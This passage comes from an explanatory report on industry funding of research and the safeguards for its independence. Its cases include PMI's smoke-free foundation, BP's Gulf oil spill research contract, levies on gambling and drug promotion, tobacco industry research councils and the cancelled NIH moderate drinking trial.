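The original pledge let the yearly amount depend on the foundation's "requirements and operations", according to Tobacco Tactics. In September 2020 PMI and the foundation signed a revised agreement that set the payments at $45 million for 2020 and 2021 and $35 million a year from 2022 to 2029. By 2022 the $35 million had become a maximum, and PMI paid the minimum, half that amount. According to tax returns, payments since 2017 total $407 million, about 42% of the original pledge.

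Nothing suggests that PMI made these cuts to punish the foundation for a finding. The foundation may have had trouble spending the money, because many of the people it hoped to fund turned it down. In January 2018 the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada said their schools would not work with the foundation, according to *Heated tobacco products*, a review of the industry's strategy. BRAC Bangladesh, a development charity, announced in 2019 that it would return its grant. Whatever PMI's reasons, the foundation had planned for 12 years of steady income, and that income fell by nearly half in the third year.

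The revised agreement also weakened the promise of independence. The original had promised freedom from PMI's "influence", direct or indirect, while the new one promised freedom only from "improper influence" and confirmed that the foundation could exchange information with PMI. Joanna Cohen and other tobacco researchers argued in the BMJ's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* (2021) that this made it clear the foundation was not independent. A ban on all influence may have been unrealistic, since any grantee has to talk to its funder about some things. But under the new wording someone had to decide which influence was improper, and the foundation still needed PMI's next payment.

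Cohen's criticism carries extra weight because the foundation had cited her work in its defence. In 2009 she and several colleagues published criteria for when tobacco companies' support for research might be acceptable. Yach said the foundation had put these criteria into practice, but Cohen disagreed.

In *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs and activities*, Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) studied the foundation from 2017 to 2021 and found marked similarities to earlier corporate attempts to influence science, including research friendly to the tobacco industry. They searched for known industry tactics but did not run the same search on an independent foundation, so some of the similarities might also appear in foundations without industry funding. Gilmore's group at Bath receives money from a Bloomberg Philanthropies programme that opposes the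 tobacco industry.

According to its tax returns, the foundation spent almost a third of its $80 million budget in 2019 on salaries, public relations and legal fees, and only about one in six of its grantees that year appeared to be part of an academic institution.

### A final payment with no more to come

Philip Morris International (PMI) and the foundation ended their agreement in September 2023. PMI's last grant, $122.5 million, was enough to continue its most recent support of $17.5 million a year until 2030. Cliff Douglas, a long-standing tobacco control advocate who became the foundation's president the next month, said he had made PMI "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away", according to Vaping Post's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Unveils New Name, Logo and Website* (2024). The break cost PMI only 7 cents a share in 2023, when it earned $5.02 a share,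 according to its results for that year.

In May 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. It now has a policy of refusing money from makers of tobacco and non-medicinal nicotine products, according to its press release. Douglas told Asian Trader that any scepticism about its independence "can be laid to rest" (*Formerly Philip Morris-backed foundation severs ties with nicotine industry*).

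Douglas is partly right. PMI has no future payments to withhold, so a grantee whose results embarrass the company no longer puts next year's budget at risk. This is an improvement on the old pledge, and a company could offer any research body the same protection from the start.

However, the money will run out. Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking* reports that the organisation's assets fell from about $129.3 million at the end of 2024 to $115.4 million a year later, a rate at which they would last roughly eight more years. The only new donation in its 2025 tax return was $5,585 from an unnamed donor. The organisation's policy rules out tobacco money but its bylaws do not, so a board short of funds could change the policy.

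A final payment also can't undo earlier choices. PMI had helped plan the foundation, and existing grants continued under the new name. Douglas left in June 2025, and the new president had been the foundation's chief legal officer. The WHO had told governments in 2017 and 2019 not to work with the foundation, and in June 2024 it said its position had not changed.

### BP's contract for research on the Gulf oil spill

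BP made a stronger promise after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, causing a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. A month later, while its well was still leaking, BP committed $500 million over ten years to independent research on the spill. The programme became the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative (GoMRI).

The programme began with a phone call from BP's chief scientist to Rita Colwell, a former director of the US National Science Foundation. According to *From Disaster to Understanding*, the programme's own history, a central premise was that neither BP nor the governors of the Gulf states would influence the choice of research or the publications. BP made the first grants quickly, before the full rules existed. They included $10 million each for the Florida Institute of Oceanography and the National Institutes of Health (BP, 2010).

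In March 2011, BP signed a contract for the remaining $450 million with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a non-profit that represents the five Gulf states. The contract, which GoMRI (2015) published with annotations, put a board of 20 scientists in charge of the research programme. BP and the Alliance each appointed ten members. Members needed recognised research credentials, and BP could not appoint its own employees.

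GoMRI's board was less independent than it appears, because BP and the Alliance could each remove their own appointees at any time without giving a reason. HEI's funders, by contrast, can only approve or reject members of its board. But when GoMRI's board could not reach consensus, it needed a two-thirds majority, 14 of 20 votes, so BP's ten appointees could not award a grant unless at least four of the Alliance's appointees agreed.

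Blocking a decision was easier, since it took only seven votes, and a deadlock would have given BP more control. If the board could not agree on how to spend a year's money, BP no longer had to distribute it through GoMRI. BP could instead move the money to a later year's budget or, after consulting the board, set up another process to spend it on the same goals.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
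| Changing the research themes | The board, if BP agreed |
| Wording of calls for proposals | The board, with approval from BP and the Alliance |
| Choosing projects | The board alone |
| Continuing a project each year | The board alone |
| Publishing results | The researchers, under GoMRI's publications policy |
| Ending the contract early | BP, on specified grounds |

Researchers also had to certify that BP had not suggested the scope, direction or timing of their projects. This requirement was stricter than HEI's rules, which let funders comment on the plan and the draft calls and don't require applicants to disclose private contact with a carmaker.

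BP could end the contract early if the research progressed poorly, was of low quality or strayed from the call for proposals, or if someone misused the money. The board judged progress and quality, but BP decided whether the other parties had dealt with its concerns within 90 days. If they had not, BP could design a new system for distributing the remaining money.

BP also kept the money until researchers needed it, paying it out every quarter. It could question their expenses afterwards and, if it did not get reasonable answers, remove the disputed amount from a project's budget. A stricter contract would have put all $450 million into an account that BP could not control.

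Even so, BP's promise was much firmer than PMI's. BP's contract fixed the total in advance, at about $50 million a year, whereas PMI's payments depended on what the foundation needed. BP's grounds for leaving mostly concerned bad or dishonest work, but PMI could leave if the foundation changed its purpose, even if all its research was excellent. If BP and the Alliance could not settle a dispute, an arbitrator could make a binding decision.

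BP also had strong reasons outside the contract to honour its commitment. It faced criminal charges and enormous claims for damages, and abandoning research on its own oil spill would have looked terrible. The programme ran for its full ten years, but a company under less pressure might have tried harder to withdraw.

The programme funded research whose findings were probably unwelcome to BP. In 2015, for example, scientists with GoMRI funding reported that chemical dispersants, which BP had used in large quantities on the spill, could suppress the microbes that break down oil. The contract gave BP no power to stop them from publishing. This is good evidence that researchers were free to report their results, though it doesn't show whether they could choose what to study.

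### What BP's programme left out

GoMRI had five research themes: where the oil went, how it broke down, what it did to ecosystems, how to respond to spills, and how spills affect public health. None of them covered why wells blow out or how to drill more safely. The board could propose a new theme, but under GoMRI's *Master Research Agreement*, BP had to approve any change.

The themes did not cover how companies cut corners on safety, which would probably have worried BP more than a study of ocean currents. There may have been good reasons for the omission. Government investigators were already examining the causes of the explosion, and many of the scientists best placed to study the spill were oceanographers and biologists rather than drilling engineers.

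The same disaster led to another $500 million programme, which did cover safety. When BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, settled criminal charges, the US Department of Justice asked the National Academy of Sciences to run it, with a remit of oil system safety, human health and the environment. According to the National Academies' *The Gulf Research Program* (2014), the companies would pay in instalments from 2013 to 2018, and the money would go into an endowment for the Academy to spend within 30 years.

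Once the last instalment arrived, the companies had nothing left to withhold. They also had no part in running the programme. BP helped decide what GoMRI would study, but the later programme's subjects were set by a settlement with prosecutors. Who chose the subjects probably matters more for the research agenda than whether the money came as an endowment or a ten-year pledge. The later programme is hard to copy, though, because its money came from a criminal case that followed a fatal accident.

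### Britain's gambling levy

A levy can raise money before any disaster happens. Until a levy replaced them in 2025, donations from British gambling companies paid for research on gambling harm, and the charity GambleAware commissioned much of it. Their licences required the companies to give something, but they could choose how much, so a company that disliked the research could give less the next year.

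A statutory levy replaced this system in April 2025. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, collects the money. Research gets 20%, prevention 30% and treatment the rest. Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public body that funds research across all subjects, and a small portion goes to the Gambling Commission for its own research. UKRI has taken over GambleAware's role in commissioning research, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK Research and Innovation starts search for head of Gambling Research Programme*. Its gambling research programme has an average budget of £20 million a year from 2025 to 2030.

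The government justified the levy mainly by the amount and reliability of the funding it would provide. In a December 2025 statement to Parliament, a minister said the levy would provide "dedicated and sustainable" funding for independently commissioned research (republished by Parallel Parliament, 2025). The minister also wanted to fill gaps in the evidence. Researchers can do this more easily when they can plan several years ahead and don't have to worry about offending a donor.

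Companies can no longer choose which researchers to support, but they still have some say over priorities. In October 2025 the Gambling Commission published its priority research themes. Taylor (2025) writes in *From gaps to roadmaps* that the Commission drew them up with help from "representatives across the gambling ecosystem", which presumably includes gambling companies. UKRI doesn't have to follow these themes, though it would be odd for it to ignore the regulator.

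By late 2026 the levy had produced institutions and grants, but it was too early for many findings because the money had only begun to flow in the second half of 2025. The University of Glasgow's *UKRI Gambling Harms Centre* reports that in May 2026 UKRI launched a research network with 19 partnerships and an evidence centre, run by four universities, to coordinate them. Heather Wardle, who leads the centre, called the new funding a "vital reset" for a neglected field, according to *UK launches largest independent gambling harms research centre* in Focus Gaming News. Her centre depends on that funding, but few in the field would dispute that it had been short of money.

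In July 2026 London South Bank University announced UKRI funding for its work with the charity Gambling with Lives on an education programme for young people and professionals. The programme challenges the industry's advice to "gamble responsibly", according to the university's *New funding for gambling harm programme built on lived experience and evidence* (2026). That advice puts the responsibility on gamblers, so gambling companies have little reason to pay anyone to dispute it.

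The charity has a stake in the results too, since it runs the programme that the university is helping to develop and evaluate. A levy stops the company from withdrawing its money, but it doesn't remove every conflict of interest. UKRI should want someone outside the partnership to check whether the programme works.

When UKRI published a call that mentioned partnerships with industry, critics feared that it would let organisations with gambling money back in as research partners. UKRI replied that its definition of industry covered businesses in every sector, not just gambling. Will Prochaska, who campaigns against gambling advertising, welcomed the clarification but said it still left room for organisations with gambling money to steer research, according to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy*.

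A complete ban would have drawbacks, because gambling companies hold detailed records of what their customers bet and lose, and researchers may need those records to learn which games do the most damage. A levy doesn't give researchers access to them, so a company could cooperate with a study of problem gamblers' personalities and refuse to help with a study of its slot machines. Unless regulators can require companies to share the data, the companies will keep some of the influence they used to have as donors.

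### Italy's charge on drug promotion

Italy has used a similar arrangement for drug research for much longer. Under a 2003 law, pharmaceutical companies pay a charge on what they spend promoting their products, excluding staff costs. The Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA), the drug regulator, uses part of the money for research by non-profit scientists. AIFA's *Independent clinical research* gives the charge as 5%, but a 2021 law helped raise it to 7%, according to AIFA's *Self-certification and 7% contribution*.

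AIFA's programme supports studies that companies have little reason to pay for, including work on drugs for rare diseases and direct comparisons between medicines. A company that expects its new drug to do no better than an older, cheaper one can refuse to fund a comparison, but in Italy it still has to help pay for independent trials. Whatever the trials find, it can reduce its payment only by spending less on promotion.

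Scientists sent AIFA 454 proposals in one of the programme's early years, according to Fedaiisf, an association of Italian drug representatives. That suggests many researchers had questions that companies had not wanted to fund, although new funding usually attracts many applications.

AIFA has a stake in the results of the research it funds, because it negotiates the prices that Italy's public health service pays for drugs. Evidence that an expensive new medicine is no better than an old one strengthens its position, which makes it a good funder of the comparisons that companies avoid. It might be less keen to fund a trial that could show an expensive drug is worth its price, but companies will usually pay for that trial themselves.

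### What a levy leaves open

A levy takes the power to stop the funding away from companies and gives it to the government. Ministers can change how they divide the money without changing what companies pay. If a British government cut the research share of the gambling levy from 20% to 10%, research would lose around £10 million a year. The cut might even be popular, because it is easier to make a public case for patients waiting for treatment than for a study that hasn't produced results yet.

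Lawmakers can attach priorities to the money, as they did with the Italian charge. A 2021 law on rare diseases helped raise it. These diseases are a good cause, but companies also make profitable drugs for them, and lawmakers could use the same power to neglect other subjects. AIFA's research programme receives only a share of the fund, so it also competes with other uses.

Researchers may now try to guess what ministers want, as they once did with companies. UKRI's gambling programme runs until 2030 and might then be extended. A scientist planning a career in the field could hesitate to study whether a government gambling reform had failed, particularly in 2029, the year before the programme is due to end. The government also taxes gambling, so it has a financial interest in the industry's success. UKRI can protect researchers by choosing projects through expert review, but it doesn't control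 the size of its budget.

The UK government's page on the *Statutory gambling levy* describes a Levy Programme Board that oversees the system and a group that coordinates research, prevention and treatment. Some coordination is useful, since a clinic may know which questions its patients need answered. But the officials involved could press for research that supports existing services over research that might show those services don't work.

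Companies can lobby all of these bodies. They might argue for more money for treatment and less for research, or for studies of why some people are vulnerable rather than how companies design their games. Either request could sound reasonable, as research on exercise did when Coca-Cola paid for it. But a company that once could simply have given less now has to persuade ministers, the Gambling Commission or UKRI. All are subject to Britain's freedom of information law, so outsiders can ask to see what the company told them.

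## How safeguards were bypassed in tobacco and alcohol research

Tobacco and alcohol companies have funded research under rules that seem sound. Two tobacco industry bodies had boards of scientists to judge proposals, and a large trial of moderate drinking had a foundation between the companies funding it and the researchers. In all three cases, people kept the safeguard but handled some of the most important business outside it.

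| Programme | Safeguard on paper | Way around it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council for Tobacco Research | Scientists rated grant applications | Industry lawyers helped choose separate "special projects" | Lawsuits and whistleblowers |
| Center for Indoor Air Research | Scientists reviewed proposals | Tobacco executives approved some projects themselves | Two academics compared the projects, and company documents later filled in the story |
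| Moderate drinking trial | A foundation handled company donations | Officials and researchers courted the companies first | Freedom of information requests, then an official inquiry |

### The Council for Tobacco Research

In January 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer grew, seven cigarette companies and seven other tobacco businesses founded a research committee. Ten years later it became the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR). John W. Hill, the head of a public relations company, had convinced the chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

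The fullest defence of CTR comes from its last scientific director, Harmon McAllister, who testified for the cigarette companies when the US government sued them. His written testimony to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia is titled *Joint Defendants’ Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*. He had worked for CTR for 21 years and was still its consultant, so he had reason to describe it favourably.

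The Council for Tobacco Research had no laboratory and gave grants to scientists at universities and hospitals. A scientific advisory board rated the applications, and the scientific director used its advice to decide which to fund. Representatives of the cigarette companies made up the board of directors, which set the budget each year. McAllister said that these representatives had no part in choosing grants, with one exception.

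In 1964 the tobacco industry promised that doctors and scientists independent of it would set the research policy of the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR). But in 1978 CTR's directors authorised its lawyers to make sure that projects were within its "legally permissible activities". The lawyers reviewed some grant applications for several years, and McAllister understood that they also represented one or more of the cigarette companies.

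Lawyers had a much larger role in the "special projects", which CTR administered from 1966 to 1990. Company lawyers recommended these studies, and the scientific advisory board did not select them. In her 2006 ruling in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Judge Gladys Kessler discussed the special projects under the heading of joint research directed by the companies' executives and lawyers. The same part of the ruling covers the development of witnesses and several special accounts that lawyers used to pay for research.

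A lawyer defending a cigarette company wants different things from research than a scientist does. If a smoker with lung cancer sues, the lawyer can use a study suggesting that heredity causes the disease and a respectable scientist willing to explain it to a jury, but a study that settles whether smoking causes cancer may be very unwelcome.

### Honest grants for distant questions

Many of the ordinary grants went to basic biology, such as how cells work and how cancers develop, and critics complained that this research had little to do with what cigarettes did to smokers. McAllister spent about 50 pages of his testimony on whether CTR's research was relevant.

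He had some good arguments. The US Surgeon General had cited research that CTR paid for, and some of its grantees had published evidence linking smoking to disease or addiction. Basic biology can also turn out to matter a great deal. But scientists can study for decades how a cell becomes cancerous without telling a smoker whether to quit, and by 1964 they largely agreed that smoking causes disease.

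The companies could use the research for publicity whatever it found. The U.S. Department of Justice (2003) collected examples in its proposed findings, which set out the government's side of the case. In a 1970 advertisement, the Tobacco Institute, the industry's publicity arm, said that after "over 20 years of research" the question about smoking and health was "still a question", although the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) and its predecessor had existed for less than 17 years. A 1983 pamphlet advertised a "$111 million commitment" to research.

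Every new grant added to that total and suggested that scientists still had questions to answer. Michaels told the National Academies workshop that the industry also sent doctors and researchers a newsletter with stories such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men".

A scientist with an ordinary grant from the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) could do good work, publish all of it and still help the tobacco companies. The CTR's scientific board protected scientists' freedom to carry out and publish their studies. It did much less to protect the choice of research questions from the companies' influence, because it could only rate the applications it received, within a programme that the companies had set up and paid for.

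### How CTR closed

The Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) stopped approving new grants in the spring of 1997, while its member companies were negotiating with several states that had sued them. The companies agreed to dissolve CTR in their May 1998 settlement with Minnesota, and it formally dissolved that November. The Master Settlement Agreement, which the companies reached with many other states later in 1998, also required them to close CTR, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. CTR paid its existing grantees the rest of their money early.

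As a result of the lawsuits, CTR also sent about 341,000 pages of documents to the US drug regulator and put more than 1.6 million pages online.

In 2006 Kessler ruled that the companies had committed fraud. According to a finding quoted by Blackstone Today (2009), a legal blog, different defendants at different times "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" over about fifty years. It covers the companies' own laboratories as well as CTR, so it doesn't mean that CTR censored its grantees. An appeals court upheld the ruling in part. Kessler's ruling also barred US tobacco companies from re-creating the form or function of the bodies they had closed, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

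### The Center for Indoor Air Research

By the 1980s, tobacco companies had begun to worry that governments could ban smoking in offices, restaurants and aircraft if secondhand smoke harmed non-smokers. In 1988, three US companies created the Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR) to fund studies of indoor air.

*Industry-Funded Research and Conflict-of-Interest* (Barnes and Bero, 1996) found that CIAR had two ways of approving the projects it sponsored. A scientific advisory board reviewed most proposals, and CIAR called these "peer-reviewed". Tobacco company executives approved the "special-reviewed" projects without the board's review.

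About 70% of the peer-reviewed projects were about pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two thirds of the special-reviewed ones were about secondhand smoke. The special-reviewed projects were also more likely to support the industry's position, and the industry was more likely to use them to argue against smoking restrictions. Bero later returned to this research in a chapter for the European Environment Agency on how the tobacco industry influenced science.

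From 1989 to 1993 CIAR awarded about $11.2 million to peer-reviewed projects and $4 million, only about a quarter of the total, to projects approved through the executives' special review. But if projects on different subjects cost about the same, special review funded more than 40% of CIAR's research on secondhand smoke, the subject the companies cared about most.

Barnes and Bero suggested that the peer-reviewed projects gave the industry credibility and drew attention to other pollutants, while the special-reviewed ones supplied evidence the industry could use. The comparison can't show that executives changed anyone's results. The executives may have picked scientists who already doubted that secondhand smoke was dangerous, which would be the industrial selection Holman and Bruner described.

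Internal documents later showed that one such study began in 1992, when Michael Ogden, a chemist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, proposed that CIAR sponsor a national survey of people's exposure to secondhand smoke. According to *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study*, the purpose was to help the industry oppose a federal rule on smoke-free workplaces. Charles Green, who led the company's research unit on secondhand smoke, later sat on CIAR's board. The company's employees could therefore propose a study for political use and also help govern the body that paid for it.

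CIAR's interest in other causes of illness could be just as useful to the companies. A draft document from 1997 cited the rise of asthma among inner-city residents as a reason to fund research on asthma and allergies. However, *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* found that CIAR funded research that played down the harm secondhand smoke did to these residents.

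### The moderate drinking trial

Many studies have found that people who drink a little have less heart disease than people who don't drink at all. But some people give up alcohol because they are ill, which makes non-drinkers look less healthy as a group. A randomised trial avoids this problem by deciding at random who drinks.

The alcohol institute of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported a trial called Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health. It was to give 7,800 people either one drink a day or none, and count new cases of heart disease and diabetes. Five companies (Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard) agreed to pay $67.7 million of the project's cost of about $100 million, and the institute expected to pay $20 million, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018).

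NIH forbids its employees to solicit gifts. The companies' money went through the Foundation for the NIH, a separate charity that raises private money for the agency's research. Medical Brief reported that the foundation was supposed to keep the donors separate from the study.

The companies knew about the trial long before the foundation became involved. Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020), in *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, analysed emails from 2013 to 2015 that NIH had released. Two researchers first approached Diageo in 2013, and trade associations and other companies soon joined the discussions. Company executives asked whether breast cancer would be an outcome, whether to exclude women with a family history of it, and how the researchers would communicate bad results. One asked whether a narrower age range would be worthwhile.

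In 2014, researchers sought to reassure alcohol industry executives by telling them that an NIH trial of moderate drinking was "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe", according to *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report* (Begley and Joseph, 2018).

Some officials hid these contacts from the foundation and from their own colleagues. In February 2014, a wine industry blog reported that the foundation was seeking industry money for a trial. A senior staff member who knew nothing about it asked a colleague, "Anything seem broken here?" The institute's leaders agreed among themselves that it was "best not to respond right now", according to MDedge's *NIH cans study that relied on millions in funding from alcohol companies*.

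The competition for the grant was not really open either. Two or three researchers helped officials write the call for applications and then led the trial. NIH (2018) concluded that its staff had effectively steered the money to an investigator they had chosen in advance, Kenneth Mukamal of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### A design that could miss the harm

The trial began enrolling people in February 2018. After the *New York Times* reported on the contacts in March, NIH asked a group of advisers to investigate, and it suspended the trial in May. The advisers reported in June that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms". It had too few people and too little follow-up to show much about cancer, and its main measure of heart disease left out heart failure.

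A rough calculation suggests that the trial was too small to detect a modest rise in breast cancer. Suppose that half of the 7,800 participants are women, of whom 1,950 drink and 1,950 don't. If 2% of the non-drinkers develop breast cancer during the trial and a daily drink raises this risk by a tenth, there would be about 39 cases among the non-drinkers and 43 among the drinkers. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of nine, so nobody could tell whether alcohol caused the extra four.

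One of the researchers had told the industry that an important finding would be "showing that moderate drinking is safe", but the trial could not have shown this because it could not detect the best-known long-term harms. The researchers stood by the trial's scientific integrity, and its limits may have had an innocent explanation, since a trial big enough to detect a small rise in cancer would have cost far more than $100 million. Those limits were still a reason to be modest about what the trial could prove.

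The advisers wrote that the dealings between staff and industry appeared "to intentionally bias" the framing of the study towards showing a benefit, as The BMJ's *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry "bias"* (2018) reported. NIH's director, Francis Collins, ended the trial and doubted that its results could have been credible enough to influence anyone's decisions, according to MPR News (2018).

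### Why the foundation did not help

NIH found nothing wrong with its agreement with the foundation. According to DAIC's *NIH Ending Funding for Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (2018), the violations happened before the foundation was involved, and the foundation had acted properly. Having an honest intermediary still made almost no difference.

The foundation controlled how the money moved, but it could do nothing about the companies already knowing the likely design, the likely leaders and the result those leaders expected. If companies will fund a short trial that counts heart attacks but not a long one that also counts cancers, the long trial will not happen, even if an intermediary passes on the money honestly.

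The trial would have been harder to bias if the companies had paid into a general fund before anyone proposed a study. Instead, they were deciding whether to fund this particular trial. Officials thought it was very unlikely to go ahead without the companies' money, so the people designing it had to keep them interested. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that officials, researchers and executives had produced the bias together.

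The foundation may even have made the companies' funding harder to see. Its website named them, but the cover of the trial's protocol, *Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15)* (Mukamal, 2017), listed only the government institute as the funder, and so did the public register of trials. A reader of either would have thought that taxpayers were paying for everything.

NIH responded with several new rules. Officials must now discuss planned calls for applications in public, and outside scientists should not help write them. Staff who want to work with a company must describe their earlier contacts with it. The public discussion is probably more useful than the disclosure, because disclosure depends on honest answers and the officials behind the alcohol trial were already hiding things.

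Stopping the trial was expensive and left the scientific question open. By then it had enrolled 105 people and spent $4 million of public money and, according to Healio (2018), $11.8 million of private donations, or about $150,000 per participant. The National Academies' *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts* reached no conclusions with a high level of certainty, which would probably require a randomised trial.

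Such a trial can be funded without the alcohol industry. The European Research Council is funding one in Spain that is meant to include more than 10,000 drinkers and compare giving up alcohol with drinking moderately, according to *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events*.

### Second channels, early contact and the final say

A scientific board protects only the grants it reviews. At both CTR and CIAR, panels of scientists awarded most of the grants, which made the bodies look better than their other projects deserved. If independent scientists choose 90% of a body's grants, executives can still use the remaining 10% for the studies that matter most to them. A body should therefore send every grant through the same review, or at least state beside each published study who approved its funding.

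Contact before a call for proposals is harder to forbid, because funders often know things that researchers need to know. HEI's funders, the carmakers and the EPA, comment on draft calls, but both know that this happens and neither chooses the applicants. In the alcohol trial, by contrast, the future grantees promoted their own study to its future funders, and some officials hid this from colleagues. BP's oil spill programme addressed such contact directly by requiring researchers to certify that the company had not suggested their projects. Researchers can lie on such a form, but they risk losing the grant if someone finds emails that show otherwise.

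Executives can also have the final say over research without formally approving it. At CIAR they approved projects openly. The alcohol companies had no vote on the trial, but they had much the same power over it because they could refuse to pay. It is unclear whether the Frontier Model Forum's own staff chose the grantees in the AI Safety Fund's second round. If they did, the round would resemble CIAR's second route, though nothing suggests that anyone used that power to get a particular result.

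### Is tobacco too extreme a case?

Someone at HEI or an AI company could fairly object to the comparison with tobacco. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, and tobacco companies couldn't fix this without giving up most of their business. They also faced lawsuits that might have ruined them. Carmakers can sell cleaner engines, and AI developers can often repair a fault a researcher finds, so both have reasons to want some bad news. It would be wrong to assume carmakers or AI developers are running a secret campaign just because tobacco companies did.

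Industry funding may not have biased all alcohol research. McCambridge and Hartwell (2014), in *Has industry funding biased studies of the protective effects of alcohol*, compared long-term studies with and without possible industry funding. They found no sign that the funding affected results on heart disease or overall deaths. For stroke, however, studies with possible industry funding found that drinkers had a 12% lower risk, while the others found no clear difference. *The emperor has no clothes*, a later study of reviews of the evidence, found that all the reviews by authors with industry links reported benefits from low levels of drinking, while the wider literature was mixed.

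Tobacco companies did not invent these methods by themselves. The US sugar industry set up a research foundation in 1943, 11 years before the tobacco companies did. The tobacco committee then hired the sugar foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. Hockett was still there in 1983, when he helped explain CTR's work to the newly hired McAllister.

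The tobacco industry also looks uniquely bad partly because courts forced its companies to release internal documents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that few such documents are available from alcohol companies. It is therefore unclear whether alcohol companies have behaved better or have only kept their documents more private.

Some lessons from tobacco depend on the companies' intentions. A body whose funders want to prolong doubt for as long as possible may be impossible to fix, and later experience with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World gives little reason for optimism. But this doesn't justify refusing all industry money or treating every conversation with a funder as corrupt.

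The warnings about second channels, early contact and the final say apply even without such intentions. In the alcohol trial, the researchers approached the companies first, and government officials helped them. They may well have believed that moderate drinking was good for the heart and that only companies would pay to prove it. People like that work in every field where money is short, and a rule that works only when everyone distrusts the funder would not have stopped them.

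The safeguards also did not reveal that they had been bypassed. The *New York Times* obtained emails and travel records about the alcohol trial because NIH is a public agency and has to answer freedom of information requests. Private research bodies and trade associations generally don't have to.

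## How outsiders judge independence

Safeguards are partly meant to persuade outsiders that a research body's findings deserve trust. In experiments they only partly succeed, because people react strongly to a company's involvement and much less to the rules that limit its influence. Specialists can use published criteria to judge a body more carefully, but only if it discloses enough about how it works.

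### Doctors and company-funded trials

In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) asked 269 internists to assess invented trials of three invented drugs. They varied the rigour of each trial, for example by changing the number of patients and the length of follow-up. They also varied the funding statement, so that the same trial might appear to be funded by a drug company or by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

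The doctors recognised the better trials, but they trusted company-funded ones less whether the methods were strong or weak. According to a summary in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025), they were about half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one. If that figure compares odds, as is common in such studies, the share of doctors willing to prescribe a drug would be about 43% after a company-funded trial if it were 60% after an NIH-funded one.

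Some of this suspicion is reasonable, but the doctors probably applied it too evenly. Barrios and colleagues pooled medical research on sponsorship and found that the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times higher in industry-sponsored observational studies than in others. The difference was much smaller in randomised trials. A doctor who discounts a large randomised trial as heavily as a weak study may ignore good evidence. In the doctors' defence, even a rigorous trial can use a poor comparison drug, and its readers can't see the trials the company didn't publish.

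The effect may also be smaller in ordinary practice. The doctors knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), so they may have been unusually alert to it. A later randomised trial among general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence.

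### Does a government partner help?

HEI's founders hoped that a regulator's involvement would make research credible. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, tested a similar idea on the US public. They described a planned study of trans fats in food to 526 people, each of whom saw one of 15 combinations of four partners: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. Participants then rated how fair they expected the research to be, from 1 to 7.

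Including Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.92 points. The campaign group raised it by 0.41, but the government agency made no difference. In a second experiment, 627 people read about research on genetically modified grain, and the government partner was the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates food. Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.73 points, and the regulator again made no difference.

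When the researchers asked another 222 people to explain their views, 77% of those who read about a partnership with Kellogg's made a negative comment, compared with 28% of the others. One person wrote that a food company's involvement "makes me think of the tobacco industry and all that corruption".

These results suggest that joint funding may not win over the public, but they don't show that it fails to protect research. The experiments involved research partners, not funders, and participants weren't told that a regulator might have opposing interests. HEI also needed mainly to convince the EPA and the carmakers, who knew far more about its rules than someone who has read a short description online.

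### Do people respond to safeguards?

In *Conflict of interest mitigation procedures may have little influence*, Besley, Zahry and colleagues (2019) tested three safeguards: an arm's-length agreement to keep the other partners from influencing the university's researchers, an independent advisory board, and a promise to make all data and analyses public.

Including Kellogg's in a partnership lowered the fairness rating by about one point in the first experiment, which had 1,263 participants. The table shows how much each safeguard raised the rating, averaged across all the partnerships.

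| Safeguard | Change in fairness rating (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Arm's-length agreement | +0.42 (0.22 to 0.63) |
| Independent advisory board | +0.28 (0.08 to 0.47) |
| Open data | +0.17 (−0.03 to 0.37) |

The researchers call these effects small, but an arm's-length agreement offset about two fifths of the loss of trust that Kellogg's caused. The experiment may also understate the effect of safeguards, because all participants read that the partnership was introducing a procedure to reduce conflicts of interest, even those who never learned what it was.

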